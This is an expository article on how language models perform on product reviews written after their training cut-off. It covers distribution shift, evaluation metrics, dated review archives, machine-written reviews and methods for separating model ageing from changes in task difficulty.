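# How well language models handle product reviews written after their training cut-off

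## Language models, training cut-offs and review data

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. It learns to do this from a very large collection of existing text. Its training cut-off is the date after which no text entered that collection. Developers usually state this date, but the effective cut-off can differ, and researchers then have to infer it by testing the model. People keep using a model long after its cut-off, on text written since then. For example, a retailer may want a program that sorts this week's reviews by whether the customer was pleased, including reviews of products launched last month. Researchers use large archives of dated reviews to measure whether the time between training and review makes models worse at this task.

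### From pretraining to a star rating

Developers build a model in stages. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts a hidden or following word in the collected text and adjusts its internal numbers to make the correct word more probable next time. This produces a general-purpose model.

One way to adapt a language model to a task is fine-tuning, which means training it further on labelled examples of that task. For *WILDS*, a set of tests of how models handle unfamiliar data, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on a million Amazon reviews, each labelled with the reviewer's star rating. Another way is zero-shot use, which means giving the model an instruction ("Is this review positive or negative?") with no worked examples or further training. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT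 and nine other models zero-shot, partly because most researchers lacked the resources to train the largest models, or even load them.

A fine-tuned model has two cut-off dates, one for its pretraining text and one for its labelled data, and they can differ. In the Amazon experiment by Koh and colleagues, the labelled reviews ended in 2013, about five years before BERT was released. BERT's pretraining text could therefore include words that became common after 2013, but the model learned how words relate to star ratings only from reviews written in 2013 or earlier. A zero-shot model is not fine-tuned on labelled reviews, so it has only its own training cut-off.

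### What a random test set hides

The usual way to test a classifier is to shuffle the labelled examples, train the model on some and score it on the rest. When the reviews span many years, a model tested on a review from March 2016 has also trained on reviews from that month, often about the same products and in the same phrases. The score therefore measures how well the model handles reviews similar to those it trained on. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, point out that such a score can be high even when the model fails on later data.

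Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared random test sets with fresh samples on seven language tasks. For three of the tasks, the fresh sample was the most recent data. A program that sorted headlines by news genre made 68% fewer errors than random guessing on a random test set, and 62% fewer on headlines from the following year. The gap can be much wider. In *EUROPA* (2024), a test of extracting key phrases from court judgments, a model scored 14.1 points higher (out of 100) under a random split than under a chronological one. In *Narratives to Numbers* (2025), however, news classifiers trained on articles up to 2005 scored about as well on articles from 2006 to 2012 as classifiers trained and tested on random draws from the whole period. One model scored 77.07 on the later articles and 76.65 with random draws, and another scored 77.16 and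 77.52. In both *EUROPA* and *Narratives to Numbers*, the two splits put different documents in the test set, so some of each difference may come from easier or harder documents. Still, a random split alone does not show how large the gap is.

Statisticians treat a body of text as a sample from a distribution, roughly a population of possible texts, some more common than others. Text from the same population as a model's training text is in-distribution for that model, and any other text is out of distribution. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hotel review given to a model trained on appliance reviews, and note that the population can also change over time. It is hard to prove that a review is out of distribution for a chat model whose training data are secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest thinking of their test reviews as "out-of-example", meaning only that these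 particular texts did not appear in training.

Robustness to out-of-distribution text is different from adversarial robustness, which is resistance to deliberately altered inputs. An attacker takes a text the model handles correctly and makes the smallest change that produces an error, such as misspelling the one word that matters. Adversarial robustness is measured by the worst case over all small changes. Out-of-distribution robustness is measured by average performance on text from a different source that nobody has altered to mislead the model, such as a customer's review of a gadget that did not exist two years ago. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Koh and colleagues note that image models that withstand artificial corruption can still do badly on photographs from a new source.

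### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let X stand for the text of a review and Y for its stars. P(X) is then how common each kind of text is, P(Y) is the share of each rating, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each rating given the text. Holzinger and Colletti use this notation to separate three changes that time can bring:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays put. Reviews of air fryers appear where there were none, but "broke within a week" still goes with one star.
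- Label shift: P(Y) changes. Five-star reviews rise from 60% of the total to 70%.
- Concept drift: P(Y|X) changes. "The battery lasts a full day" once went with five stars for a phone and now goes with three, because buyers expect more.

These overlap. The share of a rating is the sum, over all texts, of how common each text is times how often it earns that rating:

P(Y) = Σₓ P(Y|X = x) · P(X = x)

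The mix of star ratings can change only if customers write different things or attach different stars to the same things. If only the wording changes (pure covariate shift), the old rule for turning words into stars is still correct, and a model fails only where it cannot interpret the new words. If customers attach different stars to the same words (concept drift), the rule itself is out of date, and a model needs newer ratings to correct it.

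### Stars as labels

The standard task is to predict a review's rating, from 1 to 5 stars, from its text. Many researchers simplify the ratings to positive and negative, or add a neutral class for three stars. Holzinger and Colletti instead have the model predict a number and penalise the squared error, so the penalty on a five-star review is 1 if the model predicts 4 and 16 if it predicts 1.

Product reviews are better suited than most text to studying how language models perform over time. Every review has a date, and the writer's rating serves as a free label, whereas most language tasks need paid annotators. Hundreds of millions of reviews are available.

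The star rating is also a weak label, because the text of a review does not always point to one rating. McAuley Lab's *Amazon Reviews 2023*, the documentation of a large public archive, includes a sample review of a beauty product that calls the items "lightweight and soft but much too small for my liking". The customer gave three stars, but a careful reader could as easily have guessed two. Restaurant reviews often praise the food and complain about the service, and a single number has to cover both. Patil, Bacha and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with examples from Yelp in *Beyond the Star Rating*.

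Estimates of how often stars and text disagree depend heavily on what counts as disagreement. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that 3.9% of about 10 million Amazon reviews are wrongly labelled, after excluding two-star and four-star reviews as too ambiguous. An algorithm flagged 533,249 reviews as suspicious, and five crowd workers judged each of 1,000 drawn at random from these. For 732 of them, fewer than three workers agreed with the original label. A majority backed the algorithm's alternative in only 302 of those cases, and the workers reached no majority in the other 430, which means that much of the measured error is ambiguity.

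Studies that keep the middle ratings report far more. *Fault in your stars*, *Fault in your stars* (2017)

A manual check of 8,600 Android app reviews found that about 20% had stars that did not match the text. One cause is that some users edit their text without updating the stars. Abaiyan, Sutharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Fault of Our Stars*, found a mismatch in 18.6% of 16,156 reviews of Sri Lankan tourist attractions, most often positive text with three stars or neutral text with four or five. But they judged the text with a language model that was right on only 83% of a hand-labelled sample, so an unknown part of the 18.6% is the model's error.

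Reviews whose star ratings do not follow from their text limit how well any model can score. If the share of such reviews is the same every year, it lowers early and late scores alike and has little effect on a comparison between them. But the share may not be constant. Abaiyan and colleagues found that the mismatch rate varied with the year of travel, and a rise in careless ratings would have the same effect on scores as a model becoming outdated.

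### Accuracy, macro F1 and perplexity

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, so 8 right out of 10 reviews is 80%. It is misleading when one answer dominates, as it does in reviews. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026), a study of 13.8 million company reviews from 2023 and 2024, 71.5% of the reviews had five stars and 15.1% had one. A program that always answered "five stars" would be 71.5% accurate on those reviews without reading them. The same program would be 38% accurate on a random sample of Yelp restaurant reviews that Patil and colleagues drew, because 38% of those had five stars. Accuracy figures from two collections are therefore not comparable on their own.

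Macro F1 corrects for this by counting every class equally. For each class one calculates precision (of the reviews the model put in the class, the share that belong there) and recall (of the reviews that belong there, the share the model found), and combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The program that always answers "five stars" has a precision of 0.715 and a recall of 1 on the five-star class, which gives an F1 of 83.4. The other four classes get 0, so the average is 16.7.

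Abaiyan and colleagues compared models on 300 hand-labelled reviews. One ready-made model had an accuracy of 73.0% but a macro F1 of only 28.1. A program that gave the same answer for every review would get the same scores if that answer were correct for 73% of them.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next word, and lower is better. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next. Suppose a model gives the next two words of a review probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/16, the square root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Researchers don't need star ratings to compute perplexity, so they can compute it on any dated text. But a model can give a new brand name a low probability, which raises perplexity, and still predict the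 review's rating correctly.

### The collections

Most work on Amazon reviews uses two versions of one archive. The older version, described in Ni's *Amazon Review Data (2018)*, holds 233.1 million reviews from May 1996 to October 2018 and remains online mainly so that others can reproduce past results. Koh and colleagues used this version. The newer version, from McAuley Lab, holds 571.54 million reviews in 33 product categories, from May 1996 to September 2023. Each record gives the rating, title, text, product, reviewer identifier, whether Amazon verified the purchase, and the time of the review to the second or finer. Holzinger and Colletti drew 300,000 reviews from seven of its categories, all from 2014–2023.

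The Yelp Open Dataset covers local businesses rather than products, and restaurants make up a large part of it. It held almost 5 million reviews from 12 metropolitan areas when Yelp (2017) announced it. Yelp has since replaced it several times, and the areas covered have changed. According to SJSU's *New Version of the Yelp Dataset!* (2022), the 2022 release covers 11 areas, a different set from the two releases before it. Comparing an old release with a new one therefore means comparing different cities as well as different years, so a test of how performance changes over time has to stay within a single release. Patil and colleagues counted 4.7 million restaurant reviews from 2005 to 2022 in the version they used, each with its text, star rating and date.

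Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT, whose training text reportedly ran to 2021, on a much smaller set of 331 reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online retailer. The reviews came from a collection released in 2022.

Some dated collections reach past September 2023, though none is a successor to the Amazon archive. *Rakuten Data Release* (Nakayama, Hikichi and colleagues, 2025) describes 7.29 million Japanese hotel reviews from 2009 to 2024, with dates and ratings, open to academic researchers. *A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) provides reviews from several European countries, written between 2012 and 2024 and hand-labelled for sentiment towards each aspect of a shop. The company reviews in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* stop at the end of 2024. If a model's cut-off is in 2025 or later, none of these collections contains reviews written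 after it.

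## How reviews change over the years and why that can mislead a model

Researchers can use archives of dated reviews to see how customers' writing and ratings have changed, without running a language model. These changes can cause a model to make errors because newer reviews may contain words it cannot interpret, give five stars less often than the reviews it was trained on, or use the same words with different star ratings.

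### New products and new complaints

New products bring new terms to reviews. Qin, Zhang and Bu (2021), in *Exploring the Distribution Regularities of User Attention and Sentiment toward Product Aspects*, collected more than 340,000 reviews of three smartphones from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so their software first had to split the text into words. It could not recognise terms introduced with the new phones, so the researchers had to add them to its dictionary by hand.

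Current language models break an unfamiliar word into shorter pieces, and they can classify "MIUI keeps crashing" as a complaint even if their training data never mentioned MIUI, a phone operating system. A new name causes more trouble when it carries the opinion. A reviewer who calls a kitchen gadget "the next Juicero" means it as an insult, but a model trained before that company's expensive juicer failed in 2017 has nothing in its training data to show this.

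Customers also find new things to complain about. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines reviews of technical and trade non-fiction in which readers suspect that a machine wrote the book. They have some reason for suspicion, since by one count the paper cites, monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the 2025 titles contained AI text. A model trained before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 might treat "ChatGPT could have written this" as a neutral remark.

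### Shorter reviews with more opinion in them

The style of reviews can change even when the kind of product stays the same. In *Natural Attribute-Based Shift Detection*, Park, Hong and colleagues (2021) compared Amazon book reviews from different years and found that they became gradually shorter between 2006 and 2014. They also trained a program to tell positive reviews from negative ones, took the 100 words it relied on most, and narrowed these down by hand. Over the same period, the remaining words made up a growing share of each review. Each year's sample contained 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative reviews, so a change in the balance between the two cannot explain the trend, but a change in which books people reviewed, or in who reviewed them, could.

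Most of the change between 2005 and 2013 came after 2011. Park and colleagues trained a small model on reviews from 2005 and measured how far later reviews lay from these in the model's internal representation. They then calculated how often a review from a later year lay further away than one from 2005. A figure of 50% would mean that the two years looked the same. The actual figure was 51.5% for 2006, 55.6% for 2011 and 75.5% for 2013.

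A measured change in the text of reviews does not by itself show that a model does worse on them. A short review full of opinion words may be easier to classify than a long plot summary that ends with one sentence of judgement, and the model trained on 2005 reviews grew more confident on later ones. Checking whether it also made more mistakes requires scoring it on reviews from both periods.

Very short reviews can also be hard because they contain little evidence. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* reports that in a random sample of 1,000 reviews from one category of the 2023 Amazon archive, 10% had fewer than four words and 10% had more than 60. Trends in other kinds of text are a poor guide to how the length of reviews changes. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) examined three large collections of web text that developers use for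 pretraining, the longest-running of which covers 2013 to 2025, and found that the typical document became longer over the years.

### A different mix of stars

A model can go wrong when the mix of ratings changes, even if satisfied and dissatisfied customers write exactly as they did before. Suppose the phrase "it's okay, I guess" appears in 1% of positive reviews and 4% of negative ones. If 85% of all reviews are positive, a review with this phrase is more likely to be positive than negative:

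P(positive | phrase) = (0.85 × 0.01) / (0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 0.04) ≈ 0.59

If the positive share falls to 75%, the same calculation gives 0.43, and the best guess is now "negative". A model that learned the old mix will keep predicting "positive". This label shift also produces concept drift, since the right answer for the phrase has changed, but correcting it requires only the new share of positive reviews. Clear-cut reviews are much less sensitive to the mix, because satisfied customers rarely write "broke within a week".

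Evidence on how ratings have changed is limited. Qin and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Matakos and Tsaparas that average ratings tend to become more polarised over time. Fortune (2019) reported that ReviewMeta, an independent project that vets reviews, found no rise in Amazon's overall average rating in 2017 and 2018. These findings are compatible, because the overall average can stay the same while some products' ratings rise and others fall. Polarisation could even make later reviews easier to classify, if fewer of them fall in the ambiguous middle.

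Concept drift in which customers use the same words but give different star ratings is harder to observe, because a researcher has to find similar statements about similar products in different years and compare their ratings. Abaiyan and colleagues found that mismatches varied from year to year, which is consistent with such drift, but the language model they used may also have made different errors on reviews from different years.

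### Sudden events

Some changes happen within days or weeks. Patil and colleagues counted Yelp restaurant reviews from 2005 to 2022. If a model is trained on the reviews up to 2019 and tested on the rest, reviews written during the COVID-19 pandemic appear only in the test set. If the model's score falls, the cause could be the pandemic or ordinary change over time, and a single comparison of early and late years cannot separate the two.

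Researchers can isolate an event's effect by comparing reviews from just before and just after it with a group that the event should not affect. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* did this for ten dates in 2023 and 2024 on which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cut a price or released a model. The comparison group was verified reviews, which the review site Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience. The researchers reasoned that anyone using AI to post fake reviews would mostly post unverified ones.

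In the week after these dates, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46. New models, rather than price cuts, drove the effect. The researchers suggest that firms were using AI to attack competitors, though they add that Trustpilot's filters may instead catch self-praise more reliably. They found no significant change in the reviews' length or similarity to one another. The label shift is so small that even a classifier that misread every additional one-star review would lose only about a third of a percentage point of accuracy on unverified reviews.

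### Reviews written by machines

The same study could not estimate how many reviews AI writes in total. It could detect only the response to each price cut or new model, and only in reviews that Trustpilot had not removed. Most attempts at a total use a detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written.

Knight and Bart (2023), in *Generative AI and User-Generated Content*, ran the ZeroGPT detector on reviews from before and after ChatGPT's release. The share it flagged rose from about 3% to about 6% among Amazon reviews of cameras and related products. Among Yelp reviews of San Francisco restaurants, it rose from about 1.5% to 3.5% in early 2023, then fell to 2.5% over the summer. Few customers had access to a capable language model before ChatGPT, so most of the earlier flags were probably false alarms. The increase, about three points on Amazon and one or two on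 Yelp, is therefore a better estimate of the share written by machine than the total share flagged.

False alarms matter a great deal when the true share is small. Let f be the share of reviews that a detector flags, a its false-alarm rate on human text, and m the rate at which it misses machine text. The true share p is then:

p = (f − a) / (1 − a − m)

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured both error rates for four detectors. They used human texts from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. The table gives the results for the Amazon reviews, with misses shown as a range because they depend on which model wrote the text.

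| Detector | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Originality.ai | 1.7% | 0–1.6% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 31% | 26–51% |

Pangram's *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* shows how much a detector's error rates matter. Pangram sells the detector it used, so its figure needs independent confirmation. If the detector's false-alarm and miss rates were both 0.5%, flagging 3% of reviews would mean that AI wrote about 2.5% of them. With GPTZero's false-alarm rate, the AI-written share would be only about 0.6%.

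The rates in the table are also likely lower than they would be in everyday use. Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold on the same texts they tested it on, and 0.5% of 200 reviews is one review. Their Amazon reviews averaged 80 words, whereas 90% of the reviews in the sample from *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) had 60 words or fewer. Pangram's performance largely held up on texts under 50 words, but the other detectors performed unevenly.

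Detectors can also fail on text unlike their training data. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained a detector on machine-written Google reviews. It had an F1 score of 99.98% on further examples from the same dataset, but did worse on an outside benchmark of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. In *Can You Really Trust That Review?*, Agrahari, Kumar and Sanasam (2025) report that detectors trained on reviews from a few domains and a few language models generalise poorly. Detectors can therefore become outdated, like the classifiers they are meant to help researchers study.

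The most careful recent estimate, from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), is for web pages, not reviews. About 24% of pages had AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. The researchers corrected for detector errors, partly by using pages from before 2022 to estimate false alarms. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (roughly 80 words), which would exclude most reviews. The share among reviews has probably risen since Knight and Bart's study too, but we can't tell by how much from a figure for web pages.

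Thomas and colleagues found a similar pattern in two of their web collections. A detector's average score stayed flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply, and so did the frequency of four phrases associated with language models, such as "rich tapestry". The other trends they measured, including the growing length of documents, began well before 2022, so machine-written text may have sped them up but cannot have started them.

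Reviews do not necessarily become harder to interpret, even if many more of them are machine-written. In *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026) had a language model produce new versions of TripAdvisor hotel reviews. The new versions differed systematically from the human reviews, but a recommender system trained on human reviews still worked well on them. Systems trained on the machine-written versions did worse on both human and machine-written reviews.

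That result is limited because the researchers prompted the language model to make each text fit the customer's rating, and real machine-written reviews may fit less well. Ziv and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI-generated reviews had higher ratings than human ones and their text matched the stars less often. If such reviews became common, the same words would come to predict different stars, a change called concept drift. A model would then make more errors even if it interpreted every word correctly.

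### When the collection changes and the language does not

A collection of text can change because of how it was gathered. In all three web collections that Thomas and colleagues studied, the mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017. That year Common Crawl, which supplies the web pages in these collections, began covering many more sites. The number of sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Without the crawl's records, a researcher could easily have mistaken the shift in subjects for a sudden change in what people write about online.

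Review sites filter what they publish, and the filters change. Trustpilot reports that it removes about 6% of reviews as fake, a share that has stayed roughly constant. But the kinds of fakes it catches could change even if that share doesn't. If the filter became better at finding fake praise and worse at finding fake complaints, the share of five-star reviews would fall even if real customers' opinions stayed the same. Recent reviews have also had less time to be reported and removed than older ones, so the newest part of a collection may contain more fakes.

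The mix of verified and unverified reviews matters even more. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, unverified ratings averaged about one star lower than verified ratings of the same company, and 40% of all reviews were unverified. If a change in Trustpilot's rules reduced that share to 30%, the average rating would rise by about 0.1 stars, around six times the change that followed OpenAI's announcements.

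Sites also have different rules on AI. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, from December 2024, Amazon and Trustpilot let customers use AI to help describe a genuine experience, while Yelp requires them to write their own text. A collection that takes its early reviews from Yelp and its later ones from Amazon could therefore show a rise in machine-like writing that did not occur on either site.

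The date a collection ends can have a similar effect. JD.com accepts reviews for 90 days after a purchase, and Qin and colleagues found that customers who reviewed soon after buying mentioned more features of the phone and expressed stronger opinions. If a phone went on sale two weeks before the collection ended, the collection contains only these early reviews. The newest products would then seem to provoke stronger reactions than older ones, even if customers' eventual opinions were the same.

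Researchers can check for some of these effects by adjusting for other differences between the groups they compare. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked websites but on only 11.6% of pages from the most-linked ones. The two groups also differed in language, page length and type of web address, any of which might have explained the gap. When the researchers recalculated the figures as if every group had the same mix of these features, no group's share moved by more than 1.2 percentage points. The same method would work for reviews from different years, adjusting for product category, length and verified status instead. Researchers would need to know all three for every review, and the method cannot correct for reviews that a site deleted before anyone collected them.

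## How a time split is built and what comparison it needs

In a time split, researchers train a model on the earlier reviews in a dated collection and test it on the later ones. A score of 75% on the later reviews does not by itself show whether the model has become worse, so researchers need a second score for comparison. Using the model's score on earlier reviews, the obvious choice, can mislead them badly.

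### Building the split

Researchers who fine-tune a model themselves can place the cut at any date, because they choose which labelled reviews the model trains on. For a ready-made chat model, the cut must fall after the end of the model's training data. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of AI programming tools, took the latest cut-off among its models, 31 January 2026, and added a buffer of 30 days, so all its contest problems date from after 2 March 2026.

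Each period should supply the same number of training reviews, because a model trained on a million reviews will usually beat one trained on 100,000, whatever the reviews' dates. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One!*, studied eight language tasks, including predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews. They divided each task's data into periods with roughly equal amounts of data and trained each model on a single period. They expected a model trained on several periods to score higher, but training that way would have made the effect of age harder to isolate.

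Researchers can keep each period's natural mix of star ratings, so that the score measures how often the model would be right in actual use. Alternatively, they can draw the same number of reviews for each rating in every period, which removes label shift and shows more clearly whether the model still interprets the text correctly. Balancing the ratings this way usually gives lower accuracy, because ambiguous three-star reviews then make up a fifth of the test.

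Researchers also have to remove copies of test reviews from the training data, since a model can get those right from memory. A search for identical text misses many copies. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found repeated documents in large pretraining collections that developers had already deduplicated, including a pair that differed only in spacing. To find near-copies of a Wikipedia article, they retrieved the ten most similar documents and kept those that differed from some version of the article by less than 20% of their characters. This method would also work for long reviews. But two customers can easily write "great product" independently, and deleting all such repeats would make the test harder than handling real reviews.

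The same reviewer can also appear in both the training and test data. Some people give five stars to nearly everything, and a model may learn to recognise their turns of phrase. If the test reviews are from 2018, a model trained on reviews from that year is more likely to have seen other reviews by the same people than a model trained on reviews from 2014. The newer model would then score higher partly because it had learned those reviewers' habits. Researchers can prevent this by assigning each reviewer permanently to either training or testing.

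Separating products in the same way discards many reviews. Suppose 70% of reviewers and 70% of products go to training, and researchers keep a review only if its reviewer and its product are on the same side. About 49% of the reviews remain for training and 9% for testing, and the other 42% are discarded. Separating products also changes what the test measures. A retailer that retrains its model benefits partly from training it on reviews of this year's products, and a test that separates products leaves out that benefit.

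Researchers train each model several times and average the scores, because chance differences in training, such as the order of the examples, slightly change the result. Luu and colleagues averaged five runs, and Holzinger and Colletti averaged three for their text models. Researchers should not use reviews from the later period to choose settings such as the number of passes through the data, because this gives the older model information that would not have been available at the time.

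### What a fall in score contains

Let S(a→t) be the score of a model trained on period a and tested on period t. Suppose a model trained on reviews from 2014–15 scores 80% on other reviews from those years, and 75% on reviews from 2018–19. The raw difference, S(a→t) − S(a→a), is −5 points. Now suppose a comparable model, trained on reviews from 2018–19, scores 78% on the same 2018–19 test. Adding and subtracting this score, S(t→t), splits the raw difference into two parts:

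S(a→t) − S(a→a) = [S(t→t) − S(a→a)] + [S(a→t) − S(t→t)]

−5 = (78 − 80) + (75 − 78) = −2 − 3

The first bracket compares two models, each tested on its own period. Neither is out of date, so the two-point difference reflects a change in difficulty. Later reviews might be shorter, for example, or have more careless star ratings. The second bracket compares the old and new models on the same reviews, and the three-point difference is the loss caused by temporal misalignment. Training on newer reviews would recover only those three points.

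An old model can lose accuracy because of its age even when its score rises on later reviews. If the old model had scored 80% on the earlier reviews and 81% on the later ones, its score would have risen by one point. If a new model had scored 84% on the later reviews, those reviews would have been four points easier, and the old model's age would still have lowered its score by three points.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) makes a raw comparison of this sort. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a success rate of 74.4% on forecasts for earlier periods, which its training data might have covered, and 72.8% on later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −5.3 to +8.5 percentage points. The researchers declined to attribute any of the difference to the cut-off, because the two groups of forecasts also differed in the number of papers and possibly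 in difficulty. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval without removing this problem.

The mix of ratings can lower a score even if nothing else changes. Take a model that correctly labels 95% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones. Its accuracy depends on how many there are of each:

80% positive, 20% negative: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 70% = 90%

60% positive, 40% negative: 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 70% = 85%

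Accuracy falls by five points even though the model is unchanged and recognises each class as well as before. Reporting recall for each class, or the average of the two recalls (82.5% for both mixes), would show that this ability has not changed. Macro F1 also barely changes here (83.8 and 83.6), but only because F1 falls for positive reviews by about as much as it rises for negative ones. In other cases macro F1 can change, because precision depends on the mix.

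A change in difficulty may not account for all five points. A model trained on the 60/40 mix would predict "negative" more often in doubtful cases. If it correctly classified 90% of positive reviews and 80% of negative ones, its accuracy on the later reviews would be 86%. If the original model was trained on the 80/20 mix, the decomposition would then attribute four points to difficulty and one to misalignment.

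### The same-period baseline

The score S(t→t) is the same-period baseline. To get it, researchers set aside part of the later period as a test set, train a new model on the rest, and test both the new model and the old one on that set. The two models should start from the same pretrained model and use the same number of labelled reviews. Luu and colleagues chose this design because it keeps the test's difficulty constant. They describe the old model's shortfall as a kind of "regret", meaning what its user loses by not having training data from the test period.

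The baseline is unreliable if there are too few recent reviews to train on. If the old model had a million labelled reviews and the new one only 50,000, the smaller training set would weaken the new model, and the drop in score caused by misalignment would look smaller than it is. One solution is to replace some of the old model's training reviews with recent ones and keep the total at a million. The resulting model has to fit both periods, so it may still score slightly lower than a model trained on a million recent reviews.

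This comparison changes only the date of the labelled reviews. Both models were pretrained on the same text, which has its own cut-off. A small difference between them therefore shows that the older labels are still useful, but not how well either model would handle words that appeared after pretraining. Luu and colleagues varied the dates of the pretraining text and the labelled examples separately. Before fine-tuning GPT-2, they continued its pretraining on unlabelled text from a chosen period.

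### Drift matrices and the degradation score

With more than two periods, researchers can train a model on each period and test every model on every period. The results form a matrix. This one uses invented accuracy figures that extend the earlier example:

| Trained on | Tested on 2014–15 | Tested on 2016–17 | Tested on 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 80 | 78 | 75 |
| 2016–17 | 79 | 79 | 77 |
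| 2018–19 | 77 | 78 | 78 |

The scores in a row come from one model on different tests, so they reflect both misalignment and changes in difficulty. Within a column the test is the same for every model, and the gap between a model's score and the diagonal entry is the loss in score due to misalignment. In the last column, that gap is three points for the oldest model and one point for the middle one. The diagonal scores, which fall from 80 to 79 to 78, show how difficulty changed.

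Holzinger and Colletti call such a table a temporal drift matrix, but they train each model on all reviews up to a given period, as a retailer that retrains regularly might do. Later models therefore have more training data as well as newer data, and a difference within a column reflects both. Luu and colleagues gave each model the same amount of data, which isolates the effect of age but is less like ordinary practice. The numbers also have to be read differently, because Holzinger and Colletti score predicted ratings by squared error, so a higher entry is worse.

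Luu and colleagues reduce a matrix to one number, the temporal degradation score. They begin by calculating how many points each model loses to the same-period baseline, and give the loss a sign:

D(a→t) = [S(t→t) − S(a→t)] × sign(a − t)

The sign is +1 if the model's training period is later than the test period and −1 if it is earlier. The degradation score for a test period is the slope of a straight line fitted by least squares to D against the training period. The task's score is the average over all test periods.

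For the last column of the table, the values of D are −3, −1 and 0, and the line has a slope of 1.5. The slopes for the other two columns are 1.5 and 1, so the degradation score is about 1.3 points per two-year period, or 0.7 points per year. The sign is necessary because models can do worse on text that is older than their training data as well as on newer text. Without it, the losses would form a V around the test period, and a straight line fitted to them would be nearly flat.

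The average gives equal weight to models older than the test reviews and models newer than them, although only the older ones matter to a retailer interested in future reviews. A straight line also cannot distinguish steady decline from a sudden loss, such as one during the pandemic. Because the score is a loss per period, researchers must convert it to a common length of time before comparing tasks with different periods. Luu and colleagues report a correlation with each score to show how closely the losses follow the line.

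### Models that cannot be retrained

Outside researchers can't train a new version of a closed chat model on reviews from a chosen year. They can, however, compare an older model with a newer one whose training data reach past the later test period. Suppose they obtain these accuracy figures:

| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 84 | 80 | −4 |
| Newer model | 88 | 87 | −1 |

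The newer model scores higher on both sets, which may only mean that it is a better model. But its score drops by one point on the later reviews, while the older model's drops by four. If the later reviews are one point harder for both models, misalignment accounts for the other three points of the older model's drop. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences.

The comparison assumes that, apart from the cut-offs, the change in reviews would have affected both models equally. That may be false when the models differ in ability. Suppose the older model's error rate rises from 20% to 30%, and the newer model's from 10% to 15%. The older model's rate rises by five percentage points more, but both rates grow by half, as one would expect if the later reviews were simply harder. Researchers cannot tell from the data which measure is right. They also have to assume that the newer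 model was not trained on the test reviews, because that would raise its score.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) shows how the difference in ability can make such a comparison unreliable. The researchers grouped models by whether their cut-off fell before or after a test's release, to find out whether exposure to the questions had raised scores. In a set of 69 models, only a few old, weak ones were unexposed. For one test of school mathematics, the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on how the researchers averaged over the questions. They obtained a stable estimate only with a test released in the middle of the range of cut-offs, so that the two groups overlapped in ability. A comparison using reviews would therefore need several older and several newer models, with some overlap in ability between the groups.

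Another option is to follow one model across its own cut-off and use other models to remove changes common to all of them. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) did this with seven models that rated companies' 2024 earnings calls on sentiment and 12 other measures. One model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had its cut-off in July 2024, and five others had cut-offs outside that year. The DeepSeek model's average distance from the seven-model consensus rose by 0.028 after its cut-off, from 0.457 to 0.485. Removing the monthly pattern common to all the models reduced this increase to 0.020, and the study found no significant change for sentiment. The calls had no correct ratings, so the study measured disagreement between models rather than accuracy. The same design could measure accuracy on product reviews, with star ratings as labels.

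### Finding out when the training data end

These comparisons require each model's cut-off date, and developers' statements are not always enough. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists stated cut-offs as late as June 2026 but reports finding none for the models of DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. A stated date may also cover only pretraining. Post-training, in which developers train the model further on instructions and examples of good answers, can use later text. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has pretraining data up to September 2025 and post-training data up to May 2026.

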